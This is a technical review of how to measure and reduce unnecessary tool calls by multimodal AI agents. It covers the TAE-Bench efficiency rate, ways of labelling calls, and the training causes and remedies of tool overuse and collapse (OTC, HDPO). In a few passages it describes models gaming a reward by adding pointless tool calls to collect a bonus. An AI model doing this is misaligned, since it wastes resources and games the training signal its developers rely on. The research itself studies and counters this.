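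Let D be the set of calls that were first to meet a condition, and P the earlier calls that prepared them. For a run with T calls, not counting the final submission:

U = |D ∪ P|

effective interaction rate = U / T

A model's overall rate is the average over the tasks it solved. A call counts once, however many conditions it meets.

The rate is a proportion, so it can be high even when an agent makes many calls. In an audit of 32 receipts, GPT-6.1 Sol combined the receipts into four sheets and finished in 14 calls, while GPT-6.1 Terra ran text recognition on each receipt separately and made 50. Both succeeded. Each of Terra's 32 readings could earn credit because it covered a new receipt, even though Sol's approach made 32 separate readings unnecessary. Liu, Tan and colleagues recommend reporting the rate together with the number of calls.

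### Results on TAE-Bench

Liu, Tan and colleagues tested 27 models. The table shows some of them, with "rate" short for effective interaction rate. Call counts are averages per task and include failed runs.

| Model | Routine: solved | Routine: rate | Routine: calls | Strategy: solved | Strategy: rate | Strategy: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 81.8% | 14.7 | 65.1% | 52.4% | 26.2 |
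| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.2% | 79.9% | 14.9 | 51.2% | 60.6% | 23.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 93.2% | 72.1% | 18.6 | 60.5% | 50.2% | 24.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.8% | 75.6% | 17.8 | 60.5% | 46.2% | 34.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 66.9% | 74.1% | 15.7 | 41.9% | 54.6% | 22.6 |
| Gemini-4-Argon | 83.8% | 66.1% | 21.1 | 39.5% | 54.9% | 21.2 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 90.5% | 50.7% | 32.9 | 65.1% | 33.9% | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.1% | 37.1% | 50.8 | 41.9% | 22.3% | 92.7 |

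Astra had the highest rate on routine tasks and Sol had the highest on strategy tasks, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the lowest on both. Accuracy and efficiency often did not go together. For example, Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved the same number of strategy tasks, but Kimi made more than twice as many calls.

Each model's rate covers only the tasks it solved, so a weaker model's rate may be based on easier tasks. Comparing two models on the tasks that both solved avoids this problem. On 158 such tasks, Astra averaged 15.2 calls and Terra averaged 18.9, and Astra's rate was 8.2 points higher. On 127 tasks that both Kimi models solved, Kimi-K3.1-Pro averaged about three fewer calls than Kimi-K3, but its rate was 2.6 points lower.

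The labels also show which kinds of calls account for the differences between models. MiMo-V2.6-Pro made 4.6 fewer calls per task than MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Redundant calls that were not exact repeats accounted for 82% of the difference, while repeats and errors accounted for 8%. Between Qwen3.8-Max and Hunyuan hy4, the shares were 84% and 1%. A program that detects only identical calls would have missed most of the difference in both cases.

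All 27 models had lower rates on strategy tasks. They may have wasted more calls there, but the graphs may also have missed more of the useful ones. On a geometry problem, Kimi-K3.1-Pro built several candidate shapes, compared each with the image and chose the right one. It made 35 calls, and the graph credited eight of them. Ruling out a wrong candidate is useful, but it may not meet any condition in the graph. Liu, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a finite graph can leave out useful exploration.

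When an agent confirms a fact with a second tool, the method also gives the second call no credit for that fact, even if there was good reason to doubt the first result. Some users will want such checks, so RideWay's human preferences, covered in "Choosing how thorough the agent should be", are relevant here.

How accurate are the labels? Liu, Tan and colleagues describe a careful test. Two reviewers label complete trajectories without seeing the automatic labels, settle their disagreements and calculate two error rates:

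miss rate = useful calls that the program did not credit / all useful calls

false-credit rate = useless calls that the program credited / all useless calls

They consider a miss rate of up to 10% acceptable and set no limit for false credit. But they report no results from this test, so the accuracy of the labels is unknown. Although they reviewed the graphs for every task, that review did not check labels on new trajectories. The study of NTEP-R, covered in "Crediting each call for the evidence it adds", did audit its call labels.

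Errors of this size would noticeably change the measured share of useful calls. If 80% of an agent's calls were useful and both error rates were 10%, the measured share would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If the error rates were the same for every model, they would shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. But the program recognises only certain ways of using a file in Python or shell code, so it may miss more preparatory work by models that write unusual scripts.

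### The café calls under each method

The table assumes the reference list contains calls 1, 2 and 4, and the evidence graph has conditions for the café's name, founding year and age. The second column repeats the earlier verdicts for comparison.

| Call | Unnecessary? | Reference list | Model judge (ToolTurns categories) | Evidence graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crop the sign | No | Match | Efficient | Effective, because call 2 used the crop |
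| 2. Read the name | No | Match | Efficient | Effective |
| 3. Read the name again | Yes | Extra | Redundant | Repeat |
| 4. Search for the founding year | No | Match | Efficient | Effective |
| 5. Subtract the years | Yes | Extra | Efficient or redundant | Effective |

The crop gets credit in the evidence graph because text recognition read the image file that the crop had saved. This result depends on how the condition for the name is defined. If a view of the sign is enough to meet it, as a view of the receipt is for TAE-Bench's receipt condition, the crop meets the condition first and call 2 counts as redundant. That label would be correct only if the model could read the enlarged sign without text recognition.

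All three methods flag call 3, the repeated reading, but they would treat a reasonable retry differently. Suppose the first reading had run without an error but returned a garbled name, and an identical second call had returned the right one. The reference list would still count one of the two calls as extra. The judge should label the second call a justified retry. The evidence graph would credit neither reading, because the first didn't meet the condition and the second is a repeat, and the crop would lose its credit too. Repeating a web search often changes the result, though repeating text recognition on the same image rarely does.

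Timeouts are less of a problem for the graph. If a web search failed and the agent tried again, the graph would label the failed call an error and the successful one effective. The judge could accept both calls as reasonable decisions, while comparison with the reference list would again mark one as extra.

Under ToolTurns' instructions, the judge considers whether a call gave new information and whether better planning could have avoided it. For call 5, the calculator call, the answer to both is arguably yes, so two judges could reasonably choose different labels. The evidence graph credits the call because it was the first to produce the age. The café agent therefore scores 4/5 (80%). If it had done the subtraction without a tool, it would have scored only 3/4 (75%), despite making one fewer unnecessary call.

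None of these methods tests whether the model could have subtracted 1987 from 2019 by itself. Testing that requires running the model again without the calculator.

### Choosing a method and auditing its labels

Reference lists work best for tasks with few reasonable solutions, such as updating a database. They are easy to apply once someone has written them, but they wrongly penalize agents that find a different good solution.

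Evidence graphs handle different routes better and suit teams that will compare many agents on a fixed set of tasks. TAE-Bench cost about $12,000, or $63 per task, including task design and evaluation. The graphs need particular care on open-ended tasks, where it is hard to list every useful intermediate finding in advance.

For live traffic, where nobody has prepared the tasks, a model judge is usually the only practical choice. It should receive the images as well as the text, because the text alone doesn't show whether the agent needed to enlarge them. It should label each call, with a separate label for harmful results. Its efficiency score should appear next to the success rate, and dialogues without tool calls should be counted separately.

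A search for identical calls is worth adding to any of these methods because it takes almost no extra work, but it shouldn't be the only measure of waste.

Whichever method a team chooses, it should check a sample by hand. The following procedure builds on the test that Liu, Tan and colleagues describe:

1. Draw complete trajectories at random from each agent, including both successes and failures. Leave out any that the team used to develop the labelling rules. Difficult cases chosen on purpose belong in a separate sample.
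2. Have two people label every call independently, without seeing the automatic labels. They need the images, the results exactly as the agent saw them and the rest of the trajectory. Let them answer "can't tell".
3. For each call, ask whether the agent already had the evidence, whether a later call or the answer used the result, and whether the agent could have managed without it. If the call failed, also ask whether the agent could have foreseen that.
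4. Where the reviewers can't tell whether a call was necessary, restart the agent from just before it, block that call and see whether the answer gets worse. Do this several times, since a single run may differ by chance.
5. Record how often the reviewers agreed, then have them settle their differences.
6. Calculate the miss rate and the false-credit rate for each agent and each tool. An acceptable average can hide a method that nearly always mislabels crops.

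A small sample is not enough to tell whether the miss rate is below 10%. If the automatic method misses 5 of 100 useful calls, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. With 10 misses in 200, it runs from about 3% to 9%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than these intervals show because calls in the same trajectory tend to share errors. For the same reason, 200 calls from 100 trajectories are more informative than 200 calls from ten. If the audit leads the team to change its labelling rules, it should test the new rules on trajectories it didn't use to make the change.

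## Finding what in training causes unnecessary calls

Developers usually train a tool-using agent in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example trajectories, called demonstrations, which often come from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model's own attempts. Researchers suspect four causes of unnecessary calls: outcome rewards that don't penalize calls, demonstrations that always use tools, bonuses for tool use, and models that misjudge what they can answer without tools. Several studies also report the opposite problem, in which training makes an agent stop using its tools.

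### Outcome rewards make calls free

An outcome reward scores a correct café answer the same after three calls as after nine. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, express the consequence as a condition. A model that maximises its reward calls a tool if

P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool) > (λ/R) × extra cost of the tool

R is the reward for a correct answer, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes tool calls. An outcome reward sets λ to zero, so even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies a call. If a call brings no gain, the reward neither encourages nor discourages it.

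The evidence comes from text-only models that solve mathematics problems with Python. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use Python and then trained it with an outcome reward. Its Python calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition. Some of the extra calls may have been useful, because the trained model was also far more accurate than the original.

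A better test is to change the reward. The researchers continued training the same model but subtracted 0.05 per call from the reward for correct answers:

| Test | Accuracy, calls free | Calls per problem | Accuracy, calls cost 0.05 | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.3% | 2.2 | 92.4% | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 4.5 | 35.8% | 2.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 8.6 | 24.2% | 2.5 |

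Most of the calls on school problems were evidently unnecessary. The AIME results are less clear, since each test has only 30 problems and a four-point drop is little more than one problem. The researchers also doubled the number of attempts per problem, so the penalty on tool calls wasn't the only change.

A call count that keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off, on easy questions as well as hard ones, points to this cause. To confirm it, a developer can continue training from the same checkpoint with and without a small penalty per call, then compare the results. "Penalising the number of calls" covers how to set these penalties and how they can make tool use collapse.

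### Demonstrations that always use a tool

If every demonstration contains a tool call, the model never sees a direct answer and may learn to call a tool even when it doesn't need one. *PyVision-RL* (Zhao, Lin et al., 2026), for example, discarded every demonstration with fewer than two tool turns, but didn't test how this affected the agent.

In *Beyond the Eye*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed something like the reflex. Early in supervised training, their model used tools on nearly 100% of both easy and hard questions. By the end of reinforcement learning, with a reward that discourages tools on easy questions, it used them on about 0.2% of easy questions and 41% of hard ones. Their demonstrations included direct answers, so the result doesn't show what happens when every demonstration uses tools. If anything, it suggests that mixing in direct answers doesn't always prevent the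 reflex. Their tools are also unusual in that the model generates tokens that stand in for a cropped or rotated image, without running external software.

Models may copy the rate of tool use in their demonstrations. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations of which about 25% contained a tool call. When reinforcement learning began, their model used tools in about 27% of its attempts. They tried only one mix of demonstrations, so the match could be a coincidence.

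Demonstrations can also teach calls that the student model can't use well. *ToolVision* compared two sets of about 4,000 demonstrations. The first contained a stronger model's successful trajectories. For the second, eight judge models checked whether each tool result made the question easier to answer, and the pipeline dropped trajectories that stopped making progress. The second set also included direct answers to questions the student could already solve.

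On three high-resolution benchmarks, the model trained on the first set cropped images for 54–74% of questions, compared with 35–41% for the other model. It also took two to three times as many tool turns, and its accuracy was 8 to 17 points lower. On V\*, it scored 59.7%, down from 77.5% before any training. The stronger model could see well enough to guess where to crop, but the student that copied this guessing often cropped the wrong area.

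Measuring the call rate right after supervised fine-tuning can reveal this cause. If the rate is high and nearly the same on easy and hard questions, that suggests the demonstrations are responsible, since reinforcement learning hasn't started yet. None of these studies ran a controlled test, which would train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with tools in every demonstration and one with direct answers to the easy questions.

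### Bonuses for using tools

Some developers reward tool use on purpose, because agents often stop using tools during reinforcement learning. Zhao, Lin and colleagues call this "interaction collapse". To prevent it, they give a correct answer with n tool calls a reward of

R = 1 + 0.1n

and a wrong answer 0. When they removed the bonus, the average number of calls fell quickly and stayed low. The agent without the bonus was slightly more accurate at first but fell behind after about 500 training steps.

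The bonus favours attempts with more calls. In the café example, attempts A, B and C were correct with three, five and nine calls, and attempt D was wrong. With the bonus, their rewards would be 1.3, 1.5, 1.9 and 0. Zhao, Lin and colleagues subtract the group's mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +0.125, +0.325, +0.725 and −1.175. Attempt C gets almost six times the advantage of attempt A. If the group contained only the three correct attempts, A's advantage would be −0.27, and training would discourage it even though it reached the correct answer with the fewest calls.

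The researchers' real training runs allowed only four turns, which limits the effect. They also reduced it by training on the groups with the most varied rewards, which usually contain wrong answers as well as correct ones.

*ToolVision* argues that paying every correct tool-using attempt teaches the model that tools are always profitable. If the model can already answer a question, it can collect the bonus by adding a pointless call. *ToolVision* therefore pays only on questions where tools seem to help, which it identifies before reinforcement learning:

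1. The fine-tuned model answers each question 16 times without tools.
2. If at most eight answers are correct, it makes eight more attempts with tools available but optional.
3. The question gets a bonus of 0.5 if at least two of these attempts are correct with a tool and at most one is correct without. It gets 0.2 if exactly one is correct with a tool.
4. Questions with 9 to 15 correct answers in step 1 stay in the training set with no bonus. The rest are left out.

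The full reward is

R = A + 0.2F + wT − 0.05 × max(0, n − 6)

A is 1 for a correct answer, F is 1 for a valid format, and w is the question's bonus. T is 1 if the answer is correct, the model used a tool, and no call failed. The last term penalizes calls beyond the sixth.

*ToolVision* also trained a comparison model with a bonus of 0.2 on every question. It scored lower than the main model on all nine benchmarks, for example 77.0% against 85.9% on V\*, and made more useless calls, such as displaying the unchanged image again. The main model's bonus averages about 0.22 across the 24,921 training questions, so the difference probably comes from how the bonus is distributed across questions rather than from its size.

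Like an outcome reward, this design doesn't distinguish among the calls within an attempt, so attempts A and B at the café question would still earn the same reward. Luck can also produce a bonus, much as it inflates Tool-Gain. If a model always calls a useless tool on a question and is right 30% of the time with or without it, the question has about a 73% chance of earning the 0.5 bonus. The method works best if the fine-tuned model answers directly when it can, which a model with a tool reflex doesn't do.

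Chen and colleagues instead adjust their bonus during training. If p is the share of correct attempts in the group, an attempt with tools receives 0.15 + 0.3cos(πp) more reward than an equally correct attempt without them. This difference becomes negative when p rises above 2/3. Because p also counts attempts that used tools, it measures how hard the question is, not whether tools help. The model therefore receives extra reward for using tools even on questions that no tool can help it solve.

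Net Tool Gain measures this effect as the number of questions answered correctly only with tools minus the number answered correctly only without them, divided by the number of questions on which the model used a tool. It was 6.2% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 66.0% with the new reward. But the tool-free answers came from the base model, so some of that gain may not come from tools.

A reward bonus for tool calls is the likely cause if, during training, nearly every attempt comes to include a call while accuracy barely changes, or if correct attempts contain more and more operations that don't change the image.

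### Models that misjudge what they know

The other cause Zeng and colleagues propose is that models underestimate their own knowledge. They again tested this on text-only problems. The first test covered 16 models, the newest of which, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, have since been superseded.

Each model answered each of the GSM8K problems eight times without tools and eight times with Python available. A problem counted as simple for a model if the model answered it correctly in at least half of the tool-free attempts.

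| Models | Simple: accuracy without → with tools | Simple: calls per problem | Complex: accuracy without → with tools | Complex: calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial and large models | 93.2% → 86.4% | 0.53 | 16.4% → 46.0% | 0.58 |
| Trained with reinforcement learning to use Python | 93.2% → 89.9% | 1.42 | 18.3% → 29.1% | 1.57 |
| Other open models | 95.8% → 81.3% | 0.86 | 14.1% → 15.6% | 0.93 |

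The models called Python almost as often on simple problems as on complex ones. The accuracy losses are harder to interpret. GLM-4.6's accuracy fell 5.0 points on simple problems even though it made only 0.09 calls per problem, so the changed prompt probably caused much of the loss. Some scores also look wrong. Only 360 of the 1,319 problems counted as simple for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 1,234 for the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests a problem with formatting or grading.

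In the second test, none of the available tools was relevant to the request, so the right response was to make no call. The leading models still called a tool in 19.8% of cases, and open models in 37.5%. This is good evidence that models tend to call tools even when they shouldn't, but it doesn't show why.

The third test measured knowledge more precisely, as the share of correct answers when models attempted each GSM8K and AIME problem 1,024 times without tools. The models then made eight attempts with Python. The number of calls didn't fall consistently as knowledge rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it answered correctly more than 90% of the time without tools, but often made none on problems it almost never solved alone. Tools helped it most when its accuracy without them was between 20% and 40%, and lowered its accuracy when that figure was above about 80%.

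Zeng and colleagues call this mismatch a "knowledge epistemic illusion". But they measured the models' accuracy, not the models' confidence that they would be right. A model that is rightly confident it can answer without a tool may still call one out of habit, or because calls carry no penalty.

The remedy was direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response in a pair over the other. The preferred response had few calls, often none or one, and the rejected response had many. Calls fell by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B and 82.8% for ReTool-32B, and average accuracy rose by about 1 and 3 points, respectively. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell 10 points on one AIME test and rose 7 on the other. This training would reduce calls whatever had caused them, so its success also fails to show that the models had misjudged their knowledge.

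The paper acknowledges that its findings may not extend beyond Python and mathematics. Python often repeats a calculation the model could do itself, whereas cropping an image can reveal details the model couldn't see. Still, DeepEyesV2 also used tools about equally often on easy and hard visual questions.

A call rate that stays flat as tool-free accuracy rises can mean that the model misjudges what it can answer without tools, or that it learned from demonstrations to call them by reflex. To tell these apart, a developer could ask the model to estimate its chance of answering correctly before giving it access to tools. Low estimates on questions it usually gets right without tools would suggest misjudgement. Accurate estimates followed by unnecessary calls would suggest that the cause is habit or the reward.

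### When tool use collapses instead

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, found that an outcome reward can nearly eliminate tool use. They started from Mini-o3, which can zoom in on parts of an image, and trained it on 1,200 questions about spatial relationships in photographs. At the start, it used the tool in about 20% of attempts and scored 54.5% on the test benchmark. They compared five kinds of training:

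| Training | Attempts using tools at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 2% | 59.2% |
| Outcome reward, tools banned | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for correct attempts that use a tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Outcome reward plus a term for varied output | 3% | 62.9% |
| Varied output, tools banned | 0% | 57.8% |

The extra term, called entropy regularization, keeps the model from settling too early on one way of answering. It helped only when the model had access to tools during training. Using it for just the first 60 steps still gave 62.5%. Kim and colleagues conclude that tools act as scaffolding, meaning that early tool use helps the model learn and much of the benefit remains after it stops calling them. The results fit this account, but they report no repeated training runs, which are needed to confirm a loss as small as the 1.1 points from banning tools.

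The most accurate agent in the table hardly used its tool, so a low call rate is not always a fault. Collapse is harmful when the agent also stops calling tools on questions it can't answer without them, so the call rate on those questions needs to be checked separately.

Kang and colleagues report a milder form of underuse. Their agents could use Python, web search and an image zoom, but used tools in only 20–35% of attempts throughout GRPO training. Every tool-using attempt failed on about 40% of the questions where the agent tried a tool, while every tool-free attempt failed on about 25% of the questions where it tried without one.

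Training doesn't encourage tool calls on such questions. If some tool-free attempts succeed, the tool-using ones score below the group's average and training discourages them. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero. But part of the gap between 40% and 25% may arise because fewer attempts use tools. About a quarter of attempts do, so a typical group of eight has two with tools and six without. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, both tool-using attempts would fail 25% of the time, while all six tool-free attempts would fail less than 2% of the time.

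AXPO keeps the reasoning that led up to a failed call and has the model try several new calls from that point. For the 8B model, this raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 60.5% to 62.3%, and tool use rose by 28 percentage points during training. Simply adding a bonus for tool use to plain GRPO lowered the average on four benchmarks from 51.9% to 50.8%, and adding a penalty instead lowered it to 46.0%.

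### Why the same reward can have opposite effects

Outcome rewards, or rewards close to them, led to very different results in these studies:

| Study | Tools | Training questions | Change in tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Python | Mathematics, text only | 2.2 → 6.8 calls per problem |
| Kim and colleagues | Image zoom | Spatial relationships | 20% → 2% of attempts |
| *ToolVision*, no tool bonus | Text recognition, detection, counting and others | Mixed visual questions | Fell to zero |
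| Zhao, Lin and colleagues, no tool bonus | Python | Visual search and reasoning | Fell to a low level |
| Kang and colleagues | Python, web search, image zoom | Mixed visual questions | Stayed at 20–35% of attempts |

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that a share s of the attempts at a question use tools. These succeed with probability p_T, and the others with probability p_N. The group's expected reward is s·p_T + (1 − s)·p_N. Subtracting this from p_T gives the expected advantage of a tool-using attempt, before any division by the standard deviation:

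(1 − s)(p_T − p_N)

Training therefore favours whichever kind of attempt succeeds more often, even if the difference is tiny. If a model reads a sign correctly 95% of the time by itself and 90% of the time with a tool, the outcome reward discourages the tool. If the model is right 90% of the time by itself and 95% with the tool, the reward encourages the tool on every such question, although nine calls in ten are unnecessary. The same reward can thus produce both overuse and collapse. This is an inference from how GRPO works, and none of the five studies tested it directly.

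The starting model affects both probabilities. A model that is weak at calculation gains more from Python, which may be why the smallest of Zeng and colleagues' models, with 3 billion parameters, increased its calls fastest. This comparison between model sizes is the closest any of these studies comes to testing the effect of the starting model. Kim and colleagues saw a similar collapse with another agent on medical images, but they changed the model, the tools and the questions at once.

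Failed calls lower p_T. *ToolVision* attributes the collapse to these failures, which can occur when the model writes faulty code, the tool breaks or the model misreads the result. This explanation is plausible but untested. An experiment could make a reliable tool fail at random in 5%, 10% or 20% of calls and record when tool use starts to decline.

Question difficulty affects p_N. Tools add little on questions the model can already answer, and they don't help on questions it can't answer even with them. If most training questions favour direct answers, the model may also stop using tools on the few that need them. This too is an inference, since no study varied difficulty alone.

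Kim and colleagues tested two other explanations for the collapse in tool use. One was that attempts with tools are longer, so they are more likely to exceed the length limit and count as failures. Tool use still collapsed when the researchers left attempts that exceeded the limit out of the calculation and used a training method that reduces the bias towards short answers. The other explanation was that the training set was too small, but tool use also collapsed with a larger set of 6,000 questions.

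A developer can estimate p_T and p_N before training by having the starting model try each question several times with tools required and several times without tools. The average difference between the two, weighted by how often each kind of question appears in training, roughly predicts whether calls will rise or fall. Both probabilities change as the model learns, so the developer should repeat the measurement during training and look at easy and hard questions separately.

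## Penalising the number of calls

The most direct remedy is to penalise the agent during training for every call it makes. Results so far are mixed. Penalties worked well in Zeng and colleagues' test on school mathematics but lowered accuracy in Kang and colleagues' test. Later methods differ in how large the penalty is, which attempts it applies to and whether it varies from question to question.

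### OTC and the fewest calls that still work

The idea goes back to April 2025, when Wang, Qian and colleagues introduced OTC (optimal tool call-controlled policy optimization) in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* They assume that for each question and each model there is a smallest number of calls that still leads to a correct answer. Nobody knows this number in advance, so OTC estimates it as the fewest calls in any correct attempt at that question so far. The estimate can fall during training but never rise.

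Let m be the number of calls in an attempt, n the estimated minimum and c the maximum number of calls allowed. The reward is

R = correctness × efficiency

where correctness is 1 or 0, and efficiency depends on m and n:

| Case | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| n = 0 and m = 0 | 1 |
| n = 0 and m > 0 | cos(πm / (2m + c)) |
| n > 0 | sin(πm / (m + n)) |

If the estimated minimum for the café question is three calls, attempt A (three calls) earns 1, attempt B (five) earns 0.92 and attempt C (nine) earns 0.71. Attempt D, which made no calls and was wrong, earns 0. If the agent could answer a question without tools and the limit were four calls, a correct attempt would earn 0.87 with one call and 0.5 with four.

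Because the two parts are multiplied, a wrong answer gets no reward for using few calls. Wang, Qian and colleagues also tried adding the parts instead, and found that the model could raise its reward by making fewer calls even when its answer was wrong.

The OTC experiments used text-only agents that search for facts or write Python. The baseline was Search-R1, a search agent whose reward depends only on the answer. In the table, accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the reference, and each cell gives the baseline's result followed by OTC's.

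| Model and algorithm | Natural Questions: accuracy | Calls | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 44.9% → 44.6% | 3.28 → 1.04 | 38.0% → 38.3% | 3.74 → 1.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 39.9% → 44.4% | 1.70 → 0.99 | 34.1% → 36.6% | 2.11 → 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 40.3% → 35.5% | 1.74 → 1.01 | 27.9% → 26.0% | 1.72 → 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 40.4% → 44.4% | 1.43 → 1.01 | 31.2% → 36.5% | 1.80 → 1.39 |

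The first row is the clearest success, with about two thirds fewer searches and almost unchanged accuracy. Some of the accuracy gains in the GRPO rows may be due to baselines that trained badly, since the researchers found GRPO less stable than PPO and report that OTC delayed GRPO's early collapse.

The third row gives the results of a cruder penalty. PPO makes only one attempt per question at each step, so the PPO version of OTC has no estimate of n and always uses the cosine formula, which favours fewer calls on every question. The 3B model trained this way averaged between 1.01 and 1.05 searches on each of the seven benchmarks, including those that require several linked facts. Its accuracy fell on six and stayed the same on the seventh. It seems to have learned to search once, whatever the question. When trained with GRPO, where the reward does use n, the same model averaged 1.01 searches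 on Natural Questions and 1.73 on MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps.

The estimate of n also has a weakness. If the agent guesses the right answer once without a tool, n is zero for the rest of training, and the agent is penalised every time it later looks the answer up.

### Why one combined score is hard to tune

Many designs add the two parts instead, as in

R = accuracy reward + α × efficiency reward

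where α sets the weight of efficiency. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes the effect of α hard to predict.

The table shows the café group again, with a fixed penalty subtracted for each call. The last three columns give the advantage of each attempt.

| Attempt | Calls | Answer | No charge | 0.01 per call | 0.15 per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Correct | +0.50 | +0.56 | +1.15 |
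| B | 5 | Correct | +0.50 | +0.51 | +0.36 |
| C | 9 | Correct | +0.50 | +0.43 | −1.21 |
| D | 0 | Wrong | −1.50 | −1.50 | −0.29 |

With the small penalty, most of the spread in rewards comes from the one wrong answer, so training still encourages attempt C almost as strongly as attempt A.

With the large penalty, attempt C, a correct answer with nine calls, has a lower reward than attempt D, a wrong answer with none. Training then discourages C about four times as strongly as D. At a penalty of one ninth (about 0.11) per call, C and D would have the same reward, so GRPO would give them the same advantage.

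If attempt D had also been correct, with three calls, the rewards at 0.01 per call would be 0.97, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.97. Their standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it gives advantages of +0.71, 0, −1.41 and +0.71. Training now discourages attempt C almost as strongly as it discouraged the wrong answer in the mixed group, where the penalty hardly affected C. Reducing the penalty to 0.0001 per call wouldn't help, because its size cancels out in the division and the advantages stay the same.

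Yan and colleagues derive the first half of this problem. They write the advantage as

A = (a + αe) / √(σ_a² + 2α·Cov + α²σ_e²)

where a and e are an attempt's accuracy and efficiency rewards after subtracting the group averages, σ_a and σ_e are their standard deviations, and Cov is the covariance between the two rewards. As α shrinks, the expression approaches a/σ_a and the efficiency signal disappears. They conclude that this is why combined rewards fail to curb needless calls. But the derivation assumes that correctness varies within the group. If every attempt is right, a and σ_a are both zero, and the expression becomes e/σ_e for any positive α.

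The same penalty can therefore be too weak early in training, when most groups contain wrong answers, and too strong later, when more groups are all correct. Zhao, Lin and colleagues avoid this magnification in *PyVision-RL* by leaving out the division. Attempt C's advantage in the all-correct group would then be −0.04. The penalty would still have little influence in mixed groups, but it would be on the same scale in both kinds of group.

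The same penalty per call can also be too large for some questions and too small for others. Suppose tools raise the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 40% on a hard question and take five calls. If the penalty applies to every attempt, right or wrong, the agent earns more reward by guessing once the penalty exceeds 0.04 per call (0.2 / 5 = 0.04). On the café question, if three calls raised the chance from 10% to 90%, the penalty could reach about 0.27 per call before guessing earned more. A uniform penalty therefore tends to remove calls first where they are least likely to help, which includes hard questions as well as easy ones.

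### HDPO: scoring accuracy and efficiency separately

In April 2026, Yan and colleagues proposed to keep the two goals apart until the last step. Their method, HDPO (hierarchical decoupled policy optimization), works as follows:

1. The agent makes 16 attempts at a question.
2. Each attempt receives an accuracy reward of 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for a valid format. GRPO turns these into advantages in the usual way, over all 16 attempts.
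3. Each correct attempt also receives an efficiency reward of 1/(T + 1), where T is its number of calls. No calls earn 1, one call earns 0.5 and three calls earn 0.25.
4. HDPO compares efficiency only among the correct attempts, using their own average and standard deviation. Wrong attempts get an efficiency advantage of zero. So does everyone if fewer than two attempts are correct.
5. HDPO calculates a separate training loss for each set of advantages and adds them, with a weight of 1 for accuracy and 0.15 for efficiency.

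Step 4 keeps wrong answers from distorting the comparison. If they counted as zero, they would lower the average and make slow but correct attempts look efficient.

In the original café group, attempts A, B and C have efficiency advantages of +1.03, −0.07 and −0.96. Adding the two losses is equivalent to adding the weighted advantages until GRPO's limit on update size takes effect. The sums are +0.66 for A, +0.49 for B, +0.36 for C and −1.50 for D. An attempt with a wrong answer can't gain anything by making no calls.

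The next table compares how strongly each reward favours attempt A over attempt C. It gives the difference between their advantages, first in the original group and then in the group where all four attempts are correct.

| Reward | One attempt wrong | All correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per call | 0.13 | 2.12 |
| OTC | 0.64 | 2.11 |
| HDPO | 0.30 | 0.31 |

At least in this example, HDPO's main advantage is that the pressure to make fewer calls stays about the same. The OTC row also shows that a single combined score can give a strong efficiency signal in a mixed group, so the claim that such scores can't work is too strong.

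HDPO also protects calls that help. Suppose eight attempts use no tools and two of them are right, while eight others make one call each and six of them are right. The accuracy part favours calling the tool and the efficiency part favours not calling it, but the accuracy part is, on average, about eight times as strong.

But HDPO doesn't preserve the size of the difference in calls. If only two attempts are correct, their efficiency advantages are always +0.71 and −0.71, whether they made zero and one calls or nine and ten.

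### What HDPO did for Metis

Yan and colleagues used HDPO to train Metis, an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B that can run Python, search the web and search by image. Before supervised fine-tuning, they ran all the code in the demonstrations and dropped trajectories whose code failed. They also dropped questions that the base model answered correctly in all eight attempts without tools, and had a judge model reject pointless operations, such as rotating an image that was already clear. They added demonstrations of reasoning without tools. They then used about 5,000 questions for reinforcement learning, of which 45% were on perception, 36% on search and 19% on mathematics and general reasoning.

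The ablation, which changes one part of the method at a time, varies the weight on efficiency. A weight of zero gives standard GRPO. HRBench tests vision on very large images, and the CharXiv column tests reasoning about charts from scientific papers.

| Training | V\* | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | CharXiv | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 86.4% | 78.9% | 74.6% | 46.3% | 76.3% |
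| Standard GRPO | 88.7% | 81.0% | 79.2% | 51.0% | 76.9% |
| HDPO, weight 0.10 | 88.0% | 83.5% | 81.0% | 52.7% | 77.4% |
| HDPO, weight 0.15 | 91.1% | 83.5% | 82.0% | 54.1% | 78.0% |
| HDPO, weight 0.20 | 87.4% | 82.5% | 80.5% | 51.5% | 77.2% |

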